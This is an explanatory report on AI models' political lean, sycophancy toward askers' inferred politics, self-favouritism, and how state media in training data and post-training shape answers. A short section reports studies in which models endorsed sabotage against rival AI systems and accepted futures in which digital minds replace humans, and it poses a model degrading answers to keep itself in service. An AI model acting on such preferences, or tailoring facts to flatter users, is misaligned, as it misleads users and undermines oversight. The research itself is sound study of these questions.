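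In *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) compare models' opinions of companies, people and countries more systematically, and report clear differences in whom the models favour. They ask which of two companies a model would work for, which it would rather see gain influence, and which it trusts more to be a force for good. For countries, they ask only the last two questions. The dashboard shows results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

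Each model gives a brief reason and then a choice, and every pair appears in both orders. A Bradley-Terry model, similar to the system that ranks chess players, turns the wins into ratings. If two companies have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that the model chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

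The Center for AI Safety asks each question only once in each order, so chance could explain the result for any one pair, although the ratings combine thousands of pairs. It also turns off the models' extended reasoning, which weakened preferences in several earlier experiments. Refusals count for neither side, so if a model often declined to compare its developer with a rival, the developer's rating would rest on fewer comparisons.

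The dashboard's system prompt may matter more than any of these. The prompt is only "You are a helpful assistant", and GPT-4o's self-preference disappeared when the model wasn't told what it was. Newer models may have learned their identity in training, but the dashboard could still understate how much a chatbot favours its maker when the chatbot's system prompt names the company.

A useful test of favouritism is whether a model rates its developer higher than the company's general popularity and the model's other ratings would predict, which is the comparison Żatuchin made for text. A high rating alone is not enough, because other models might rate that company just as highly. With only four models, there are 24 ways to match models to developers, so a pattern in which every model favoured its own developer would still arise by chance about 4% of the time.

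Models do not always favour the country they come from. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) surveyed four models and found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, favoured Western leaders, although it rated China's president, Xi Jinping, higher than the other models did. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and found that some Chinese models readily criticised the Chinese government. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

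### What would show an interest

A model could show any of these preferences without caring what happens to itself or its maker. It may favour AI text because that text is familiar. It may praise its maker because it was trained on documents in which the company describes itself favourably, or because it is playing the role of the company's assistant and speaks well of the company as a human employee might.

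Stronger evidence of an interest would be a preference that persists when names and writing styles change, and that a model acts on even when this makes it do its assigned task worse. For example, a model might give a user a worse answer to keep itself in service, even though its instructions did not encourage this. The evidence so far is against such a preference. In the study by Lehr and colleagues, preferences changed with one line of text, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not work harder for outcomes they preferred, though the outcomes tested did not include benefits to the models themselves.

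Research on how models respond to their own treatment is more directly relevant to this question. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) describes three measures of what it calls functional wellbeing: which experiences a model prefers, how it says it feels, and how it behaves afterwards, including whether it ends an unpleasant conversation when it can. These measures agree more closely in more capable models, which is some evidence that models have stable preferences about their own treatment. It doesn't show whether they feel anything or whether they care about other AI systems.

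A faction would also need some solidarity between its members. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a small exploratory test in which models accepted some futures where digital minds replace biological humans, if the welfare gains were large enough. This could reflect the view, shared by some human philosophers, that all minds count equally. The same models generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs, and some endorsed sabotage to stop AI systems they considered a threat.

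## Do language models lean to one political side?

Most language models give more left-leaning than right-leaning answers to American political questions when given no information about the person asking. But the lean can reverse when a user claims to be a conservative, and it shrinks or disappears in some tests from other countries. The size of the lean also depends on how researchers define the political middle, which they have done in several ways.

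### From questionnaires to readers

The first studies gave models political questionnaires written for people. In 2023, Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT among left-wing libertarians on the Political Compass, an online quiz with an economic and a social scale. The same year, Santurkar and colleagues found that leading models' answers to opinion surveys were closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the general public (recounted in Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*). Rozado then found a left lean across 24 models and 15 tests (reported in Barmettler, 2026, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*).

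The Political Compass quiz has flaws that make its scores hard to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out its secret scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. The quiz has hardly changed since 2001, and its centre doesn't represent the average view of any public. Random answers also tend to average out near the centre, so a weak model that ignores the questions can look moderate. The researchers then tested eight models, varying the wording, language and answer format in 300 ways. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the variations had a large effect on their scores.

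Another flaw should push scores the other way. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements in the quiz where agreeing is the right-wing answer and only 20 where it is the left-wing one. Models score on the left even though this imbalance would put a model that tends to agree with everything slightly to the right.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They had readers judge ordinary answers, because people seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a quiz. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans compared the answers without knowing which model had written them. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant, though Republicans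 thought it was stronger.

Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which they saw as the most neutral. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok and advertises its lack of bias, had the second strongest. One answer from an Alibaba model contained an argument for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, but didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated it as left-leaning. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

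Readers' impressions can't show whether an answer is accurate, and a correct answer may look slanted to someone who rejects the facts. This is less of a problem here because most of the questions were about values. The agreement between the parties also makes it unlikely that Republicans were simply objecting to answers they disliked.

### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that models adjust their answers to whoever appears to be asking. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to a user's apparent beliefs or wishes. In April 2026 they collected 30,990 responses from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass and from the Pew Research Center, which supplied a 25-question quiz and 1,540 opinion survey questions.

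Pew had recorded how supporters of each party answered the survey questions, so the researchers could calculate which party a model's answer was closer to. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", and the model picks the first. If 50% of Democrats chose the first option, 30% the second, 15% the third and 5% the fourth, their average distance from the model is 0.3 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75 steps. If the figures for Republicans are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, their average distance is 2 steps, so the model's answer counts as closer to Democrats.

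All six models leaned left on all three tests when given no information about the asker. They were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of the survey questions. The researchers then took the 500 questions that divided the parties most and added a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| What the model was told about the asker | Share of questions on which it was closer to Democrats |
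|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% to 77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The conservative sentence cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and moved all six closer to Republicans on most questions. The progressive sentence raised it by only 10 to 17 points. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher, the share stayed within five points of the default.

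Measured by distance between answers, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. Much of this difference probably comes from where the models started. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can rise by at most 25 points but fall by 75. The progressive sentence produced around half of the largest possible shift to the left, and the conservative sentence produced between two fifths and four fifths of the largest possible shift to the right. The models may therefore tailor their answers almost as readily to one side as to the other.

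Some of the effect could also come from models treating "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. But the models showed the same pattern, more weakly, when the asker claimed to work for the conservative Heritage Foundation or the liberal Center for American Progress, descriptions that sound less like instructions.

In another test, the researchers asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models named the answer most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. When the models described the likely asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

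Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default lean is partly an attempt to please an imagined asker who expects left-wing answers. The guesses are weaker evidence for this than the shifts, because a model that already tends towards one answer may repeat it when asked what someone else wants.

Users who reveal nothing about their politics still get left-leaning answers, though sycophancy may help to explain why. The researchers also described the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing homework and a retiree filling in a survey. On the distance scale, which runs from 0 to 1, these descriptions moved the answers to the right by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican.

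### What a chatbot picks up about its user

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short news items that contained evidence for both sides, such as one reporting that stricter air-quality rules had led to more investment in renewable energy but higher costs for manufacturers. Some models adjusted to the user more when the user's profile included a political label, and others when the user expressed an opinion. Giving a model a political persona of its own changed its starting position but did little to stop it from adjusting to the user.

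A model's political lean can change with who the user seems to be, even if the user doesn't mention their own politics. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 gave more liberal answers to politically charged factual questions when the user seemed to be Hispanic, female or non-binary than when they seemed to be White or male. The models gave more conservative answers to older users and to Black users. Black Americans vote heavily for Democrats, which suggests that the models were not just guessing how people vote.

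Commercial chatbots can draw on much more information because they remember earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton tested the effect of this memory in the last four days before the American midterm elections of November 2026 (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much the answers varied by chance. Two other models, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

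Turning memory on moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or roughly a tenth of a point on the rating scale. The difference came mainly from what the answers emphasised, not from their tone or sources. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers, both with memory on.

Turning memory on changed some individual answers much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices, the judges rated the answer as favouring the Democratic side with memory off and as balanced with memory on.

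The Princeton results are preliminary, but they suggest that the very large shifts Törnberg and Schimmel found are poor predictors of how chatbots behave in everyday use. Few people state their party before asking a question, and a chatbot that writes several paragraphs can adjust its emphasis without changing its position. Still, most audits send questions to a model with no memory of a user, so they would miss even this small effect.

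### Sweden, Switzerland and Germany

The left lean that models show on American politics doesn't appear consistently in other countries. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write about 107 political proposals in 77 formats, such as speeches and opinion pieces (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). Each request had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for 148,302 requests in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every text on a scale from wholly supportive (2) to wholly opposed (−2). The researchers had not finished checking these classifications against human ones when they published the study.

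All six models' responses to the neutral requests were closest to the Social Democrats, a large centre-left party, but the differences between parties were small enough to be due to chance. GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as saying that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

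However, the researchers' measure of closeness favours moderate parties. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so it would come out closest to whichever party most often answered "agree" or "disagree" instead of "completely agree" or "completely disagree", whether that party was on the left or the right.

Grok 4.3 differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. It supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, with a score of 1.2, while the others averaged about 0. It opposed introducing a third legal gender and supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act more strongly than the others did. A habit of agreeing with proposals can't explain both gender answers, because the conservative answer was "no" to the first proposal and "yes" to the second.

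By contrast, *IssueBench* (2025), an American study that used the same kind of writing tasks, found that every model was closer to Democratic than Republican voters on all but 3 of 20 issues. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Swedish politics is generally further left, so a text that looks left-wing in the United States may look moderate in Sweden. The Swedish study also used newer models, which may explain some of the difference.

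Barmettler found that the lean can disappear within a single country when the task changes. First, 66 models answered Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and generally agreed most with members of parliament from left-wing parties and least with those from right-wing parties. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendum proposals and told them to vote yes or no. One model refused almost every time. The other eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

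A tendency to vote against change probably explains part of this. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that usually votes no will agree with them less, whatever its politics. Some models also voted differently depending on the language of the question. Mistral Large voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions.

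*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found that a model giving voting advice in Germany erred in favour of the far right. The model recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with 19% for an expert-designed tool, and it recommended the left-wing party Die Linke less often than the tool did. Yet when models answered a German election questionnaire themselves in 2025, they agreed with left-wing parties more than 75% of the time, according to a study that Barmettler cites. A model's own answers therefore may not predict which party it will recommend to others.

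These differences between tests may also explain why studies disagree about Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that grouped it with the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. Researchers have tested several versions of Grok, on different subjects and in relation to the politics of different countries. Grok could well be to the left of American readers on many subjects and to the right of other models on Swedish migration policy.

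### Where the middle lies

A model can differ from other models and still be close to the political middle. When Bruinsma and colleagues compared the Swedish parties on introducing a third legal gender, three completely agreed, one disagreed and four completely disagreed. The average party position was therefore about −0.4, where negative scores mean disagreement. Grok scored −0.46 and the other five models averaged 0.83, so Grok was much nearer to the average party. Weighting the parties by their seats in the outgoing parliament would move the average further towards disagreement, because the three largest parties all opposed the proposal.

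A model's answers could be compared with public opinion instead of the average of the parties, but a model that sides with the majority can also look partisan. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans support a measure. A model that supports it agrees with most people in both parties, but Törnberg and Schimmel's method would count its answer as closer to Democrats. Some of the default lean across all 1,540 questions could come from cases like this, though such cases should be rarer among the 500 most divisive questions.

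Referendums record what the public decided. GPT-5.4's votes matched the result in 47 of Barmettler's 48 cases, which would put it very close to the political centre by this standard. But it may have learned some of the results during training. Barmettler found no clear drop in agreement on referendums held after a model's release, but had few to test.

A chatbot could instead give each side equal space, which readers in the study by Westwood and colleagues tended to see as neutral. Hall warns that this can reinforce the status quo, which is itself a slant. Someone also has to decide which views count as sides, which is hard in a country with eight parties in parliament. On factual questions, equal space can make a false claim look as well supported as a true one.

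Expert consensus is a better standard for those questions. Experts can say whether the death penalty deters murder, or how uncertain the evidence is, but they have no special authority on whether the state should execute people.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every standard of neutrality takes a position, because even silence can help one side. It proposes approximating neutrality in ways that suit the context. Auditors can at least state which political midpoint they use, since the same answer may be left of one midpoint and right of another.

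### The conservative complaint and the reply

Many American conservatives think that AI companies have built progressive politics into their models. When Donald Trump signed an executive order against this in July 2025, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI, according to Axios's *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political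 bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that we should expect models trained to be honest and harmless to lean left. An honest model will contradict people who deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, and such denial is more common on the far right. Hagendorff cites research in which making models more truthful on factual questions also moved them to the left. A model that gave false claims the same weight as true ones would look more neutral but be less accurate.

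This is a good defence of some left-leaning answers, but it works better for answers about facts than for answers about values. Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness supports part of the complaint. He accepts that developers train models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, values that liberals emphasise, but not to respect loyalty, authority or tradition, which matter more to many conservatives. He thinks the first set is ethically better and that neutrality between the two isn't desirable. A conservative could accept his account of how the lean arises and still object that companies have chosen a side.

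The order's first two examples are also hard to defend as honest or fair. The sex of popes and Vikings is known, and their appearance mostly is too. A rule that allows praise for every race but one treats people differently by race.

The evidence defence also can't explain why a model changes its answers to suit the asker. Whether a vaccine works doesn't depend on the asker's politics, so a model that follows the evidence should give Republicans and Democrats the same answer. Most of the survey questions in Törnberg and Schimmel's test were about opinions, which evidence can't settle as fully. But if the models' answers had reflected a considered moral position, as Hagendorff's argument would suggest, one sentence about the asker should not have reversed so many of them.

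## How does training text pass on the preferences of those who wrote it?

A language model learns to reproduce what is common in its training text, so whoever publishes most on a subject has the most influence over what the model writes about it. Researchers have found human stereotypes in programs trained on ordinary web pages, and signs of Chinese state news in the training data of American models. Models also tend to describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

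### Why common views win

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 1,000 documents contain the phrase "the country's elections are", and the next word is "fair" in 800 of them and "rigged" in 200. If the model gives "fair" a probability of q and "rigged" the rest, its average penalty is

−(0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q)).

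The penalty is 0.69 when q is 50% and 0.64 when q is 95%. It is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 80%, which is the share of documents with "fair". Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text, whether or not the elections were fair.

The number of authors makes no difference either. If one ministry issued 700 of the 800 favourable documents, they would have the same effect as 700 by independent writers. Without the ministry's documents, only 100 of the remaining 300 would say "fair", and the best value of q would fall to 33%.

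A language model predicts each word from the text before it, including which language that text is in. If "fair" mostly appears in Chinese documents where "rigged" mostly appears in English ones, the model can learn both patterns and continue text in each language accordingly. A single publisher can more easily dominate a subject in a language that has little other text about it. Post-training starts from these frequencies, though the resulting chatbot won't simply repeat them.

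### Stereotypes in ordinary web text

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) gave an early demonstration in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They studied GloVe, a program that represents each word as 300 numbers, based on the words that appear within ten words of it. Its developers had trained it on about 840 billion words of web text. Words that tend to appear near the same words get similar numbers, and cosine similarity (cos) measures how close those numbers are.

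The researchers used this measure in place of reaction times in an implicit association test. For a list of pleasant words, A, and a list of unpleasant words, B, the association of a name w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

A name with an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.25 to the unpleasant ones would score 0.05. To compare two sets of names, the researchers divided the difference between the sets' average scores by the standard deviation of all the names' scores. By convention, a result of 0.8 is large. Names common among White Americans were more closely associated with pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, with a result of 1.41. The result was 1.50 for names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment.

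Caliskan and colleagues tested GloVe word vectors and found every human association they looked for, including men with careers and women with family. They also found that, across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual share of women in that job. GloVe learns facts about the labour market and prejudices about names in the same way, from how often words appear near each other.

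The study used the web text as it was, so it couldn't show which writers were responsible. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) later presented a method for tracing such associations to their sources in the training text. Researchers can also train a model on text from a known source, as Hu and colleagues did with partisan Twitter posts.

### State news in the training data

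Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined one source, state media, in much more detail in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May. They ran six studies, five of them about China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department tells newspapers to run government-scripted articles. They combined about 530,000 articles that they had traced to such scripts with about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's president, Xi Jinping.

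They looked for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They counted a web page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so most of the text reached the collection through other websites.

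OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether their models could recite the state articles. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the articles, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. The models came close to the original ending for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. That was at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, even though the state phrases had more possible endings and should have been harder to guess. The models were therefore probably trained on the articles, but recitation alone can't show that this changed the opinions they express.

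### Adding state news to a model

To test for such a change, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on news that the state controlled but had not scripted, and a third on general Chinese web pages without state material. The unscripted articles matched the scripted ones in broad topic, year and length. All the copies then had the same post-training, mostly in English, and answered 144 questions about China. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable than the one from a version with no extra pretraining.

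After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The table shows how each version of the model answered one question after 64,000 examples.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government |
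| General Chinese web pages | Yes, with the Communist Party in charge |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The differences were not always so clear. All four versions answered yes when asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, though two added reservations.

This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training text and kept the rest the same, so it alone directly shows that state media can cause a slant. The effect is probably smaller in commercial models than in this experiment. Llama 2 started with little ability in Chinese, and the state news came last in its training, when new text has the most influence on a model. The slant was also smaller when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. The general result held when they repeated the experiment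 with the newer Llama 3.1.

The slant was strongest in Chinese. Among the other languages, it carried over most to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and less to English. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of news, their answers should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

The researchers put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that a reader couldn't tell which language the model had used. Nine research assistants compared each pair. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, no more than chance would produce.

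When a model judged answers to a larger set of questions about China, it rated the answer in Chinese as more favourable 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. The figures were 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which might reflect how Chinese media cover friendly governments.

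The researchers found the same pattern with questions from real users. They used 822 questions that people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. In a sample of 98 conversations about Chinese politics, almost half of the users asked ChatGPT to write something, often for school or work, and about 30% wanted information or an opinion. Some of the slant could end up in essays and reports whose readers don't know that a model wrote them.

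These tests show that switching from English to Chinese changes the answer, but not why. State control of the press is one possible explanation, but people who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China's government even without it, and a model would learn that too. The Llama experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable, though less than scripted news did. However, the state also censors the internet those pages came from.

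### Thirty-seven other countries

If state control of the media matters, other countries should show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that each country's media would probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

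The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government when asked in the national language rather than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States in the same languages, so these languages don't make models more positive about governments in general.

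This comparison shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, in how much text they put online and perhaps in how their citizens feel about the government. The researchers accept that each of their six studies could be explained in other ways, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six.

### Newer models

Most of the models in the paper date from 2023 or 2024. The researchers have since repeated three of the studies on current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to their *Model Audit*, all of them still gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Chinese leaders and institutions. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that in the comparison between countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. A correlation of −1 would mean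 that the answers became more favourable in exact step with falling press freedom.

The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases, but changes to the test could explain part of the increase. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the new models were told to continue the text without comment and were allowed longer answers. The comparison between languages also changed, because the researchers now leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost a quarter of the questions.

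A model can favour one side even if its answers differ little between languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system. The *Cross-Model Audit* also compared models within each language and found that DeepSeek was the most favourable to China in both.

A model can give consistent answers in two languages on some subjects. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models with ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, in English and in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. Fifteen models took inconsistent positions, but GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 got perfect scores in both languages. However, ten questions are a narrow test, and the later GPT-5.4 showed a gap on Chinese leaders and institutions.

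### Does English text have a slant of its own?

These comparisons use English as the baseline, but English text isn't neutral either. A writer on the blog flyingpenguin objects that the tests Waight and colleagues use on Chinese propaganda apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources, such as the heroic account of George Washington.

A version of this objection could apply to the results for the 37 countries. English-language newspapers may be especially harsh about repressive governments. If so, an answer in Turkmen could look favourable to Turkmenistan only because the English answer was so critical. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern held for all four models with Spanish, and for all but Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. The Chinese result is more useful because Spanish-language newspapers may share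 the attitudes of English-language ones.

If English text flattered the American government, models should describe it more favourably in English than in Chinese, but Waight and colleagues found no clear difference. This test would miss an American view that models repeat in every language. English makes up most of the training text for leading models, so its assumptions may well shape their Chinese answers too.

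The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the English answer as the correct one, but it doesn't make the two cases equivalent. American newspapers can attack the government, and the training data includes those attacks along with the praise. The views most likely to pass into a model unnoticed are those that nearly all American writers share, because the text contains little that disputes them.

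### Writing for the machines

Governments published propaganda long before language models existed, and Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on models has so far been unintentional. But a government that knows about this influence has a reason to publish more, and a chatbot could repeat its message without revealing the source. The researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot on one subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is spoken mainly in one country.

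A state that controls its newspapers can meet these conditions more easily than a lobby group or company can. But the mechanism isn't limited to propaganda. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way.

Chatbots also search the web while answering, so a publisher can affect an answer with a single page on the day it appears, whereas training text has to be collected first and usually needs repetition to have much effect. According to a memo by FDD (2026), an American advocacy think tank, chatbots often direct users to state media because those sites are free, while prominent Western newspapers charge readers. This doesn't show that any government made its news free to reach chatbots, since free access also helps propaganda reach people.

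### Choosing the text

Developers choose which websites to collect, which languages to include, what to discard and how often to train on each source. Meta included very little Chinese text in Llama 2's training data, which kept out nearly all Chinese state news but also nearly everything else written in Chinese.

Cost also affects which text developers choose. FDD reports that most major newspapers block AI companies from collecting their articles because the companies don't pay for access. A developer that relies on free text will therefore collect less independent journalism and a larger share of state news, even if nobody at the company has any view about China.

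Filtering can help, as it did when Hu and colleagues removed the most partisan sentences from Twitter posts, but common methods would miss much of the state material. CulturaX's creators had already deleted duplicate pages, but the state text remained because most of the matching pages copied only part of an article. Blocking known government and news sites would remove at most 12% of the matching pages.

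A developer could instead remove every page that contains a scripted phrase. That would catch more, but would also remove foreign reports that quote the Chinese government to criticise it. Someone would also have to decide which governments' phrases to look for, and whether a health ministry's advice counts. No filter can restore criticism that censors have deleted or that people in China decided not to publish.

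## How do builders' goals and instructions shape a model's policy advice?

Builders influence a model's policy advice by choosing whose ratings to train it on, writing rules for it and giving it a system prompt. Experiments that isolate each of these steps show that any of them can change a model's answers. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a builder intended a slant, because most companies publish little about these choices and the same slant could come from the training text.

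Medicare for All is a proposal to give every American government health insurance. Economists can estimate its cost, but whether it is worth the cost depends partly on people's values. If a user asks a model whether Congress should adopt the plan, no answer will seem right to everyone, so the builder's choices can greatly affect the model's answer.

### The same sentence before and after post-training

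Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 prompts, most of them unfinished sentences, to Meta's 2024 base model Llama 3.1 8B and to the assistant Meta made from it. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and an attack on the Democrats, while the assistant described the proposal neutrally. The base model wasn't consistently conservative, since it continued a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". It seems to have matched whatever political voice the opening words suggested.

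Tam also examined the numbers that each model computes internally as it reads. In earlier work on the assistant, she had found a pattern in these numbers that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across the 84 prompts, scores on this pattern ranged over 1.75 points in the base model and only 0.40 in the assistant. But the pattern remained in the assistant, and artificially strengthening it produced partisan text, though sometimes for the wrong party. Post-training had apparently trained the model to give balanced answers without removing its ability to write like a partisan. This could explain why one sentence about the asker changed so many answers in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment.

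Other models also become more neutral at this stage. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models on political questions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3% to 22% for Gemma, from 0% to 11% for Llama and from 5% to 16% for Qwen.

It is less clear whether post-training also moves the remaining answers to the left. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were further right and that later training moved them left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that OLMo 3, whose training data is public, already leaned left before post-training. All versions of the model favoured a larger welfare state, a category that includes Medicare for All.

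The same study used language models to classify samples of the training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in OLMo 3's pretraining data, and by 6.3 to 1 and 4.5 to 1 in two sets of post-training data, which contained less political content overall. On eight policy issues, the model's positions had a correlation of more than 0.9 with those in its data at every stage. These results suggest that post-training strengthened a lean that was already there, though they don't prove that the documents caused the model's positions.

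### From ratings to rewards

To train a model on raters' choices between answers, a company usually first fits a *reward model*, a second model that scores each answer to predict those choices. As in the Bradley-Terry ratings on the AI Values Dashboard, the gap between two answers' scores gives the chance that a rater prefers each one. For a reward model, the gap is the natural logarithm (ln) of the odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer.

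Suppose answer A stresses that Medicare for All would insure everyone, and answer B stresses the taxes needed to pay for it. If 80% of liberal raters and 30% of conservative raters prefer A, a panel with equal numbers of each will prefer it 55% of the time. The reward model will score A higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. If four fifths of the raters are liberals, the panel will prefer A 70% of the time and the gap in scores will be 0.85.

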